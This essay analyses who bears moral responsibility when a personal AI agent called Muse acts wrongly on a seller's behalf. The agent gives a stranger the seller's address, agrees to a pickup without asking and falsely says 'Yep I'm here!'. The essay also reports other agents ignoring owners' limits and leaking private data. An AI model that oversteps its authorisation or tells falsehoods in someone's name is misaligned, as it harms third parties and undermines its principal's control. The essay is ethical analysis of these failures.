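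In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's system was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency but had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish also discusses a feature Tesla proposed in 2015 that closely resembles a permission prompt. The driver would "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal.

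She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, but objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who put off repairs. Not every failure is blamed on the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents.

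The keyboard sale only partly fits the idea. The buyer gave Robb the bad rating, and Singleton said Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission, which made the software look faultless. But most headlines named Muse or Meta. Unlike most sellers, Robb reviews technology for a living and had an audience for his screenshots.

Rules that require human oversight can create crumple zones on a larger scale. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm. According to *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (University of Michigan Ford School, 2025), one reason oversight fails is that overseers are on a tight schedule and "have many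 cases to review".

Anthropic likewise opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules. Green's conclusion would be less welcome to a vendor. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win democratic approval after a public review.

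A company could meet the demand for evidence fairly easily. Meta, for example, could test how many people notice an address in a prompt before relying on the prompt to protect them. Public review is harder to apply to an app that people choose to install, although the buyer in Toronto did not choose it.

### Asking only about what nobody can undo

Supporters of human approval can accept most of this and ask for fewer prompts, reserved for irreversible actions that affect someone else. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends previews and confirmation for high-impact actions, and a general preference for reversible steps such as drafts.

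An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions might not have to ask often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer, which would mean about eight requests per thousand actions. But nearly half of all the agents' actions were software engineering. An agent that answers buyers all day would have to ask far more often, unless it asked only about messages that commit the seller to something.

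Anthropic's experiment suggests that people would read eight prompts more carefully than a thousand, since the share of testers who rejected a dangerous command fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later. But showing fewer prompts isn't enough, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early on. They were reading commands, though, and a sentence like "This tells a stranger where you live" should be easier to judge. The 39% rejection rate for plans also gives some hope that people engage with requests they can understand.

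There is little evidence from real products. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that screening actions by risk was the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and that no product had adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode has since come close to doing so. Its reviewer allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

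Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result is better evidence for letting software handle routine approvals than for the value of the approvals still left to people.

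Simulated tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) illustrate that approval protects only against the effects a person is asked about, so much depends on which acts require it. Muse already asked before sending emails and making purchases, but the address went out in a Marketplace reply.

How the agent asks for approval matters too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes two kinds of check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user only confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent hands the step back so that a person can change the details or add information. For the keyboard, the agent could draft a message to the buyer and leave the pickup time blank. Robb could approve a finished message without reading it, but to fill in a time he would have to think about where he would be that evening.

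## Who is morally responsible when the agent gets it wrong

Suppose Muse had only reminded Robb that a buyer was waiting, and Robb had typed his address, agreed on a time, forgotten about it and gone out. The buyer's evening would still have been wasted, but hardly anyone would blame the software.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explain why in *Causation in the Law* (1959), which examines how lawyers and other people decide what caused a harm. People trace a harm back through its causes and usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are about to die out, someone else deliberately pours petrol on them, and a forest burns down. The person who poured the petrol caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette. When software reminds someone to do something,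 that person's own decision likewise comes between the reminder and the result.

But the decision must be free and informed. Suppose the reminder reads, "Your buyer is about to give up. Send your address now," when the buyer has said any day will do. Robb would be acting on a false belief, and much of the responsibility would belong to whoever designed the prompt. A countdown or a pre-filled address has a weaker effect. Robb would still know what he was sending, but designers who chose those features to hurry him would share the responsibility.

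Some people also have a duty to guard against other people's free choices. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The court held the decorator responsible because the reason to lock the door was to keep thieves out. A company is in a similar position if it knows that its prompts lead people to give their addresses to strangers without thinking.

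In Toronto, no human decision came between "always allow" and the message with Robb's address. The buyer decided to drive to the building, but he believed Robb had invited him, so his decision wasn't informed. Muse, not a human, worded the message. Hart and Honoré's approach therefore traces the cause back past Muse to Robb and Meta. It shows that both helped cause the wasted evening, but not that either is to blame.

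### Matthias's argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that sometimes nobody is responsible. He begins with ordinary machines, where the operator is responsible for what the machine does as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If you burn your house down with a candle, it's your fault, but if the candle explodes, it's the manufacturer's. A manual gives the operator control by telling her what the machine will do.

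A machine that learns doesn't keep behaving as its manual describes. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its own settings during use. The delay wasn't an ordinary defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias adds that software agents often act where their makers can't observe them, so a maker may learn of a mistake too late to intervene.

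His argument comes to this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and know the relevant facts.
2. Neither the users nor the makers of learning machines have that control and knowledge for some of the machines' particular acts.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those acts.

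Matthias assumes the third premise without arguing for it, because he regards the gap as a problem about the humans involved. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

Muse fits this argument imperfectly. Unlike the elevator, the language model behind an agent doesn't usually retrain itself on the job. But it writes its replies in response to whatever buyers say, and nobody at Meta could have predicted the exact words. "Yep I'm here!" may be an exception, because Muse's phrase "my auto-reply" suggests that a fixed rule produced it. If so, it came from an old-fashioned program, and Matthias himself holds programmers responsible for the errors such programs make.

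### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Blaming the exhausted driver for setting out at all is an example of what philosophers call tracing. (The "tracing condition" for meaningful human control is a different idea.) Tracing challenges the second premise because it counts the control and knowledge someone had earlier.

A user can be at fault in choosing, instructing or supervising a personal agent. Choosing an agent with a record of ignoring its users would be careless, and so would giving an agent a vague instruction about something important or leaving its questions unread for a week. The agent's maker faces similar choices when releasing it, setting its defaults and deciding how seriously to take complaints. Robb gave an instruction when he chose "always allow", and his fault, if any, was not finding out what it meant.

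In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas gives the difficult case of Jeff, a middle manager who lays off his staff callously without noticing it. Jeff deliberately became callous at fifteen because boys who behaved that way were popular with girls. People blame him for how he treats his staff, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that he only needed to be able to foresee treating some people badly.

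So a person can be to blame for a harm if they could foresee its type, without knowing the details. It's sensible to define the type at a level where the person could have done something about the risk. "Muse may make mistakes" is too broad, because it would make every user responsible for everything Muse did, but nobody could have foreseen something as specific as "Muse will tell a buyer at 9:27 that I'm home." If Robb could have foreseen that a reply might contain his address, he could have taken the address off his profile. It's harder to think of what he could have done about invented claims that he was at home, short of not using Muse.

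A maker can foresee much more than a user because it sees more cases. Suppose an agent sends a buyer to an empty home once in every 100,000 sales conversations. A seller who has 20 conversations a year runs a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000 and can reasonably ignore it. If the agent's users together have five million conversations a month, its maker should expect about 50 wasted trips every month. The maker can't know in advance which buyers will be affected, but it can be practically certain that some will be, and it can decide how much to spend on preventing these errors.

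Matthias rejects this kind of foresight in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee that a given elevator won't make an error. He is right, but blame doesn't usually require a guarantee. If you know your dog snaps at strangers, you are to blame for letting it loose in a park, whichever stranger it bites. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents create the same responsibility gap because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control. The dog's owner also lacks complete control, but is still to blame.

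Meta can foresee more of Muse's mistakes now than it could in September. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) describes internal posts, first reported by Reuters, in which employees flagged cases of Muse reading Signal chats and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. Perhaps they were, but Meta can't call the next one unforeseeable after receiving these reports.

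In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the elevator's maker might be to blame for selling it without adequate warnings, but he calls this "a different point". For an agent like Muse, it seems close to the main point, because most complaints about Muse concern what Meta told people and what it let the agent do by default. A responsibility gap remains if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, or if everyone knew of a small risk and reasonably accepted it.

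### Whether a gap would matter

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders do have some control over autonomous weapons. A commander who deploys one doesn't pick its targets, but whether it harms anyone still depends on the commander's order. Robb likewise decided whether Muse would deal with his buyers at all. This gives him real but rather coarse control, though it doesn't give him the knowledge that blame also requires.

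Other sceptics accept that blame will sometimes have no target, but doubt that this is a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken proper care. People accept this if engineers have reduced the overall risk, and the risk to each person, as far as is feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this restates the problem, because nobody has yet settled what proper care means for AI. Bridge builders have had centuries to work it out, whereas Muse had been available for 18 days when Robb listed his keyboard.

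In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He thinks that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as judging their character, demanding reasons and imposing sanctions. If one of these has no proper target, another may still have one. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs says that people who worry about gaps need to explain more exactly when they occur and why they would be bad.

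In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people who are harmed want someone to punish, and that if nobody deserves it they may pick a scapegoat. The buyer's bad rating for Robb may be a small example. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims become less likely to receive compensation. These dangers are plausible, but an insurer can compensate a victim without blaming anybody, and a company may be careful because it fears losing customers. Danaher later suggested, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps might be welcome. If every option wrongs someone, leaving the choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of having made it, though selling a keyboard doesn't involve such a choice.

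Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the dispute has been too narrow. They say Matthias described only a gap in culpability, meaning that nobody is to blame. They don't think learning machines created that gap, since large organisations have long caused harms for which no individual was at fault.

They also describe a gap in moral accountability, in which people can't explain to one another what they did and why. Their example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because a program made it. Robb was in the same position when the buyer wanted to know why someone had told him "Yep I'm here!" A gap in public accountability arises when officials can't explain decisions to citizens. In several US states, for instance, private contractors couldn't or wouldn't disclose why their welfare software had made mistakes. This second gap would matter here only if a public body had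 been running the agent.

The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products make people's lives easier and that their bad effects are not her concern. She fails in this duty even if nothing ever goes wrong. This may be the most useful gap to look for with personal agents. The other gaps appear only after the buyer has driven across town, but closing this one could have stopped Muse from inviting him.

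Closing one gap may leave another open. A complete record of Muse's steps might explain what happened without making anyone blameworthy, and Meta might compensate the buyer but never explain what went wrong.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The argument's first premise seems right about blame, but people sometimes owe something for a harm that wasn't their fault. In *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone will rightly try to comfort him, but they would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a passer-by. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret, and it often brings a wish to make amends.

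Trystan Goetze applies a similar idea to software in *Mind the Gap* (2022). He argues that people who design autonomous systems are so closely connected to what those systems do that they ought to take responsibility for any harm the systems cause, even if they aren't to blame for it. Parents do something like this when they apologise for a window their child has broken. On Goetze's view, Muse's designers would have a duty to respond to the buyer, whatever Robb had permitted.

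In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, Maximilian Kiener (2022) asks whether a person can become responsible by saying so, much as a person can permit something by consenting to it. He rejects a proposal that military commanders agree in advance to be blamed and punished for whatever their autonomous weapons do. But he thinks people can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. Someone at Meta could write to the buyer, "This was our agent, and you can put your questions to us." The writer would then owe the buyer answers without admitting fault.

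Kiener's proposal suits the keyboard sale fairly well, because the buyer mostly lacked an explanation. But whoever takes on answerability needs to have one. Robb can explain what he permitted, but not why Muse claimed he was in. Meta could probably find out from its records. There's also a risk that companies will take on answerability because it requires so little of them. A promise to answer questions is useful only if the company keeps it, even when the questions are awkward. Singleton's statement that Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls" didn't explain to the buyer why he had been standing outside a locked building.

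### Whether the agent can bear some of it

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders partly reject the third premise. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own, adapts, and can do good or harm. When such a program does harm, they call it accountable, meaning that it is the source of the harm, but not responsible, since it has no intentions to judge. They argue that the proper response is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

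Grantham-Philips reports that Robb later largely disconnected Muse from his apps, so Floridi and Sanders might say that he imposed one of the penalties they describe. But people also disconnect a leaking dishwasher without holding it morally responsible. Calling Muse accountable in this sense identifies what needs fixing, but not who, if anyone, owes the buyer something.

Christian List makes a bolder suggestion in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Many people think a company can be responsible for what it does, even though it isn't a human being. List thinks an AI system could be responsible on the same grounds if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options morally, and can act on its judgment. Muse faced such a choice, at least if the model wrote "Yep I'm here!" Current language models can also explain why it's wrong to tell a buyer you're at home when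 you're out.

It is less certain whether such a judgment controls what the agent does. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an agent that recognised it should consult its owner before giving a stranger access to files, and then complied with the stranger anyway. People also do things they know they shouldn't, and others blame them for it. Blame can influence people partly because they have something to lose, whereas an AI agent, as Cheong and colleagues point out, has no assets, reputation or freedom at stake. A company has at least assets and a reputation to lose. For high-stakes uses, List would have regulators require either that a system can function as a moral agent or that someone else has agreed to bear the liability. The second condition is much easier to check than the first.

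*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds the language model responsible for responding to a prompt, the company that builds the agent responsible for acting on the response, and the agent responsible for using its tools, because none of them had to do so. It gives the agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility". It isn't obvious who owns Muse, which works for Robb but runs on Meta's computers. If the owner is ultimately responsible for everything, holding the language model responsible too changes very little.

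In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), Petar Radanliev thinks this way of talking does harm because it lets people use their machines to avoid blame. He compares AI with older stories of artificial servants, such as Talos, the mechanical guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem, a clay protector from Jewish folklore that humans could switch off. For each story, he asks what authority people handed over, how they could stop the servant and how it failed. He concludes that responsibility belongs to "those who delegate and design".

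This conclusion rests partly on his definition of moral agency, which requires understanding moral norms and being able to answer for one's acts. List could accept the definition and say that a future system might satisfy it. For Muse, Radanliev's view seems more sensible, since Muse can neither apologise meaningfully to the buyer nor repay his petrol money. But it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility for the keyboard sale between Robb, who delegated it, and Meta, which designed the agent.

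### The problem of many hands

Even "Meta" refers to many people. One team may have trained the model, another written the reply template and a third worded the permission prompt. Many agents also involve work by several companies. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Each person contributes a little to the result and can truthfully say that the harm depended on somebody else.

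This can happen even among careful people. For example, three managers at an imaginary company must decide whether to launch an AI sales agent. They agree to launch it only if the reply template is safe and the permission prompt is clear, and they vote on each condition separately.

| | Is the template safe? | Is the prompt clear? | Would launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
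| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | |

A company's three managers vote on an agent's template and its prompt. Ana votes for both, Ben votes against the prompt, and Chloe votes against the template. Both pass by two votes to one, so the company launches the agent, although Ben and Chloe thought it shouldn't. If the agent then sends a seller's address to a stranger, Ben and Chloe can each say that they voted against part of it. Ana wanted the launch, but she couldn't have brought it about alone.

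*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that a procedure of this type can always avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person decides everything. Few companies could work like that. Responsibility is fragmented when different people answer for different parts of the result, which seems tolerable as long as somebody keeps track of the parts. Ben could then answer for having passed the template and Chloe for having passed the prompt.

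The records often aren't good enough to show who is responsible. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent passes a task to a second, which uses an add-on to fetch sensitive data from another service. The log shows that the second agent fetched the data but not that the first one started the task, so an investigator might easily blame the wrong party. Robb's case is simpler, but Muse's summary doesn't settle whether the model, a template or a fixed rule produced "Yep I'm here!", and different people at Meta would probably be responsible for each.

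An outsider shouldn't have to sort this out. If a company can be responsible as a company, as List and others think, the buyer could complain to Meta and leave it to find the team at fault. But he would first have to know that Meta was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but that the people affected rarely got notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done. It also observes that the person who gives permission is often not the one who needs a remedy. This was true in Toronto, where Robb gave the permission and the buyer made the wasted drive.

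### An agent that feels like part of its user

A responsibility gap might close if an agent became so much like its user that its acts were hers. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if he always carries it, consults it without hesitation and trusts its contents. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, a paper by anonymous authors, extends this idea to AI agents. It describes an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent's trades look like ones she would have made, so they feel like her own.

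The paper's main concern is that this feeling makes her less careful. The agent begins to take advantage of less-informed traders, and she can see the trades, but they look to her like her usual strategy working well. Unlike someone who deliberately ignores a harm, she may never recognize the trades as harmful, so the paper argues that more transparency would probably not be enough to make her step in.

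None of this shows that the trades really are her acts. A person can feel like the author of something she didn't choose, and can disown something she did choose. The man with the notebook wrote or accepted its contents, whereas the investor never accepted exploiting anyone. She may still be to blame by tracing, because if she knows that familiar-looking trades escape her attention, she could ask someone else to check them occasionally.

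Robb had used Muse for less than three weeks, and its reply to the buyer didn't feel like his own at all. "That really baffled me," he told Grantham-Philips. If Muse had matched him more closely, he might have been responsible for more of its replies, but he might also have been slower to notice when it was wrong.

### Three versions of the keyboard sale

The versions of Robb's case below change one fact at a time to show how far these arguments can settle who owes what. In each, the buyer drives to the building, reads "Yep I'm here!" and leaves without the keyboard.

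| What was different | Who is to blame | Who owes an explanation | Who should repair the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb ignored a clear warning | Robb for the invitation, Meta for the false reply | Robb, and Meta about the false reply | Mostly Robb |
| Muse broke an explicit limit | Meta, if it could reasonably have enforced the limit; otherwise perhaps nobody | Meta, to both Robb and the buyer | Meta |
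| Meta's default let replies go out unapproved | Meta | Meta, though Robb should tell the buyer what he knows | Meta, which should also change the default |

**Robb ignored a clear warning.** Suppose Robb had read "Muse will give buyers your address and agree to pickup times without asking you" in the prompt and tapped "always allow" anyway. Tracing works well here because he had control when he tapped the button and knew what type of thing could happen. He is to blame much as if he had invited the buyer himself and forgotten. The fault is fairly small, and he could repair most of the harm by apologising and taking the keyboard to the buyer, as the buyer asked.

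The warning wouldn't excuse the false reply. Even if it had added that Muse sometimes says untrue things, only Robb would have seen it. He can accept a risk to himself, but not on behalf of a buyer who has never heard of Muse. Meta would still be to blame for an agent that told someone a falsehood, although the falsehood did little practical harm, since the buyer had already made the drive by 9:27 and left eleven minutes later.

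A warning also does less to excuse Meta if Meta knows that people don't read it. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. A company that has seen results like that can't treat a user's approval as proof that they understood the warning.

**Muse broke an explicit limit.** Now suppose Robb had told Muse at the start never to agree to a pickup without asking him, and it agreed to one. Something similar did happen with the minimum price on another of his items. It is hard to trace the mistake back to any fault of Robb's, because he chose a mainstream product and gave it a clear instruction. He would be more to blame if he had already seen Muse ignore an instruction and carried on as before. Robb has said he would consider turning Muse back on. If he does and it breaks a limit again, he'll find it harder to say that he couldn't have known.

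Meta's share of the blame depends on how the limit was supposed to work. If Meta relied on the model to obey, it relied on something that often fails, as the many Reddit complaints about ignored instructions show. Meta could have used other software to block any agreement to a pickup until Robb confirmed it. If it had done this and tested it thoroughly, and Muse had still arranged a visit in a way no reasonable engineer would have expected, there might be nobody to blame. This would be the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, though much smaller than he expected.

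Even then, Meta should explain the error and repair the harm, because only Meta can examine what went wrong. It also chose to release Muse, benefits when people use it, and can spread the cost of rare failures over all its users. Matthias says society uses insurance and taxes in a similar way to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Robb should still write to the buyer, since his is the only name the buyer has.

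In the last version, Robb never tapped "always allow". Meta shipped Muse with unapproved replies switched on, and he didn't know there was a setting. He had put his address on his profile, but only for buyers he had agreed to meet. Meta is to blame because it controlled the default and knew or should have known what an unapproved reply could contain. For the buyer, this doesn't change because many people at Meta were involved. Their individual roles matter to Meta, which has to find out who set the default and why nobody objected.

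Paying the buyer for his petrol would not be enough, because every other seller's account would still have the same default. Robb told Grantham-Philips that things could have been far worse "if some stranger turned up to someone more vulnerable's house". Someone choosing a setting for himself can consider his own circumstances, but a company that sets a default is also choosing for people who have good reason to fear a stranger at the door.

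The real sale falls between the first and last versions. Robb chose "always allow", but the prompt apparently didn't show him the template that contained his address. He could have considered what a reply about collecting a keyboard was likely to say, so he bears a little of the blame for the invitation. Meta bears more, because it knew what the template could send and could have asked him one more question before sending it.

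## Messages sent in a person's name and the people who receive them

The buyer thought he was dealing with Robb all evening. What he was owed, and who owed it to him, depends partly on who wrote the messages he read.

### Who is speaking

In *Forms of Talk*, Goffman (1981) separates three roles that the word "speaker" usually covers. The animator produces the utterance, by moving their lips or, in a chat, by sending the text. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. When an interpreter translates a minister's speech, the interpreter is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author of most of it, and the minister is the principal.

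The sociologist Goffman took the term "principal" from the law but used it to mean whoever the words commit. Robb is Muse's principal in the ordinary sense because Muse works for him, but whether Muse's words committed him is still an open question. Calling the third role the "committed party" helps avoid confusing the two senses.

| Message | Who composes it | Who sends it | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
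| Robb replies after a reminder | Robb | Robb | Robb |
| Robb reads and approves a draft | Muse | Muse, when Robb taps | Robb |
| Robb approves a draft unread | Muse | Muse, when Robb taps | Robb, who let others think he had read it |
| Muse replies and Robb never sees it | Muse | Muse | Robb, as far as his permission reached |

Who wrote a message matters less than people tend to assume. A president who reads out a speechwriter's text is as committed to it as if she had written it herself, and so is a seller who reads and approves a draft. The last row is the difficult case. Robb had authorised routine replies, so "Yes, still available" committed him even if he never saw it. He had not authorised "Yep I'm here!", but the buyer had no way to know that.

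The word "I" made this worse. Goffman points out that "I" refers to a figure in the sentence, who may not be the one producing it. Muse wrote "I'm here", and the "I" was Robb. If Muse had written "Matt says he's home", the buyer could have asked when Matt said so.

Sidnell's *Reframing footing* discusses the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's suggestion that these roles extend beyond speech to all human action. An agent that books a table says very little, but somebody still picked the restaurant, somebody pressed the button, and somebody has to turn up or pay.

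### Did anyone lie?

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something you believe to be false, and many add that you must intend to deceive. By that definition Robb didn't lie at 9:27, because he didn't know that anyone was asserting anything. Nobody at Meta lied either, since nobody there knew about the buyer.

Muse is a harder case. The buyer had written that he had arrived, according to Wallstreetcn, so he would naturally take the reply to mean that Robb was in the building. It may have meant only that someone was at the other end of the chat, as when people type "I'm here" after a friend writes "hello?" The reply was false on either reading, because Robb was in neither place. Sataua quotes Robb telling reporters that it was "almost like teasing the guy".

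Teasing and lying both take some awareness of the truth. In *Deciding to Believe* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined a machine that prints statements about the world. He thought that if it printed something that didn't match its internal state, it would be malfunctioning. It could not be insincere, because it never decides whether to say what it believes.

Nickel (2013) argues in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* that a machine's speech can be insincere by design. Suppose a coffee company pays the engineers of a car navigation system to make it misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass the company's shops. Drivers rely on the system, and its designers have deliberately made it unreliable. On Nickel's view, this makes its directions insincere and not just faulty, even though the system has no beliefs.

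Meta would have come close to this kind of insincerity if it had written a rule that answers every arriving buyer with "I'm here", knowing that Muse often can't tell where sellers are. But on Nickel's account, designers are insincere only if they depart from the truth on purpose. More likely, nobody thought about what the reply would mean to a man standing outside a building, which is careless but not insincere.

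*Personal Artificial Intelligence Assistants (PAIAs) are coming to your smartphone* quotes another definition of lying, which doesn't depend on belief. Evans and colleagues propose calling an AI system's false statement a lie if it has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. An advantage of this definition is that it can be tested, and Meta has records of the many messages needed to do so. If Muse has no information about where sellers are, it should wrongly say that they are out about as often as it wrongly says that they are in. If nearly all its errors keep the buyer interested, its training or its rules probably favor sales over accuracy.

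Some philosophers doubt that a program can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that, to make an assertion, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things and must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. They think language models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. The buyer did impose a sanction that evening, but it affected Robb's rating, and a bad rating for Muse would not have harmed Muse.

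Both they and Nickel allow that a program can speak for someone else. On Nickel's account, the machine supplies the content of the statement, while its force, meaning that somebody is telling you this and vouching for it, comes from a person or a company, or sometimes from nobody. He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and lets her choose the brand. If anyone asks why they bought that flour, the question goes to Bart.

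Nickel adds that this holds as long as Lisa does her job adequately. Suppose she tells the grocer that her father is waiting outside when he is at home asleep. Bart hasn't lied, but if the grocer stands in the rain looking for her father, Bart should at least go over and explain, since he sent Lisa.

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that such proxy accounts miss the duties a speaker owes personally to the listener. A friend who tells you that the bank is open on Sunday owes it to you in particular that this is true, and a stranger who overhears has no similar complaint if it is false. Löhr thinks nobody can take on these personal duties for a sophisticated assistant. He imagines one that fails to turn on the oven at six. The manufacturer can say that the device works properly and is still learning its owner's habits, so the manufacturer owes nobody an apology.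 He concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to the assistant or admit that it was never really speaking.

Löhr's argument works best for what an assistant tells its own user. He accepts the proxy account when someone orders chocolate from Amazon through Alexa, because the customer is dealing with Amazon. The buyer in Toronto likewise thought he was dealing with Robb. But Löhr is right that the duty is owed to a particular person, since Meta's public statements about Muse did not help the one man who had been told that Robb was in.

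This also affects what a recipient has reason to believe. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if machines can't be responsible for what they produce, their output can serve as a reason for belief only in limited circumstances. The buyer waited eleven more minutes because he thought the person vouching for "I'm here" could see their own surroundings. If he had known that nobody was vouching for it, he would have had little reason to stay.

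Robb was innocent on this point as long as he didn't know what the buyer had been told. Once he knew, leaving it uncorrected would have been a deception of his own.

### Whether Robb had promised anything

Muse accepted a price and agreed to a pickup between eight and ten. If Robb had typed those messages, he would have promised to sell at that price and to be there.

One family of theories bases promises on the promiser's will. Joseph Raz, in *Promises and Obligations* (1977), holds that to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. You can't do this by accident, but you can let someone else do it for you without knowing the details, as people do when they give a relative power of attorney to sell a house. On this view Robb promised only if "always allow" gave Muse the power to settle sales. He says it didn't, and if he is right there was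 no promise, even if the buyer was certain there was one.

That seems hard on the buyer, so a theory based on expectations might do better. T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known one in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks promises bind because people want to be assured of what others will do. Suppose you intentionally lead someone to expect that you will do something. You know he wants to be assured of it, you aim to assure him, and you both understand all this. Scanlon thinks you must then do it unless he releases you.

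But Robb didn't *intentionally* lead the buyer to expect anything, so he made no promise on Scanlon's account either. The two theories differ on what duties remain when there is no promise. Scanlon also defends weaker duties. One is to take due care not to lead people to form reasonable but false expectations about what you'll do, when you have good reason to think they would lose significantly by relying on them. Another is to take reasonable steps to prevent that loss if you have led someone to such an expectation, even through negligence.

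Suppose Robb was a little negligent in tapping "always allow". If he had looked at his phone at seven and seen the arrangement, he would have had to warn the buyer, though he wouldn't have had to sell him the keyboard. By his own account, he learned of it only after the buyer had made the drive. He then had to make up for the buyer's wasted evening, perhaps by paying for petrol or bringing the keyboard over, but he didn't have to honor the low price. Will theorists can accept duties like these too, but they need a separate basis for them, whereas Scanlon derives these weaker duties and the duty to keep a promise from the same concern.

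Meta arguably has a stronger duty of care than Robb. Scanlon wrote about expectations concerning one's own conduct, so his principle has to be extended somewhat to cover a company whose software creates expectations about what its customers will do. The reason behind the principle still applies reasonably well, because Meta knew that Marketplace buyers drive to people's homes relying on a message.

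None of this helps a business that uses an agent to make deals. Nickel imagines an airline whose ticketing system misses a recent price rise. The airline then says the agreements don't bind it because they never reflected its intentions. But unlike Robb, the airline set up the system to make agreements, so it meant to be bound by sales it hadn't seen and was mistaken only about the price.

Robb can't hold the buyer to the arrangement while disowning it himself. The buyer had promised to send a message before coming, and he did. To complain that the buyer never showed up, Robb would have had to treat the arrangement as his own.

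### Apologising without knowing why

Accounts differ on who wrote the 10:27 apology to the buyer. CSDN, in Wallstreetcn, says Robb wrote it, while Constantin reports that Muse told Robb it had already sent an apology from his account. If Robb wrote it, he apologised in the ordinary way, though with a poor excuse. It is less clear how to regard the message if Muse sent it before Robb knew what had happened.

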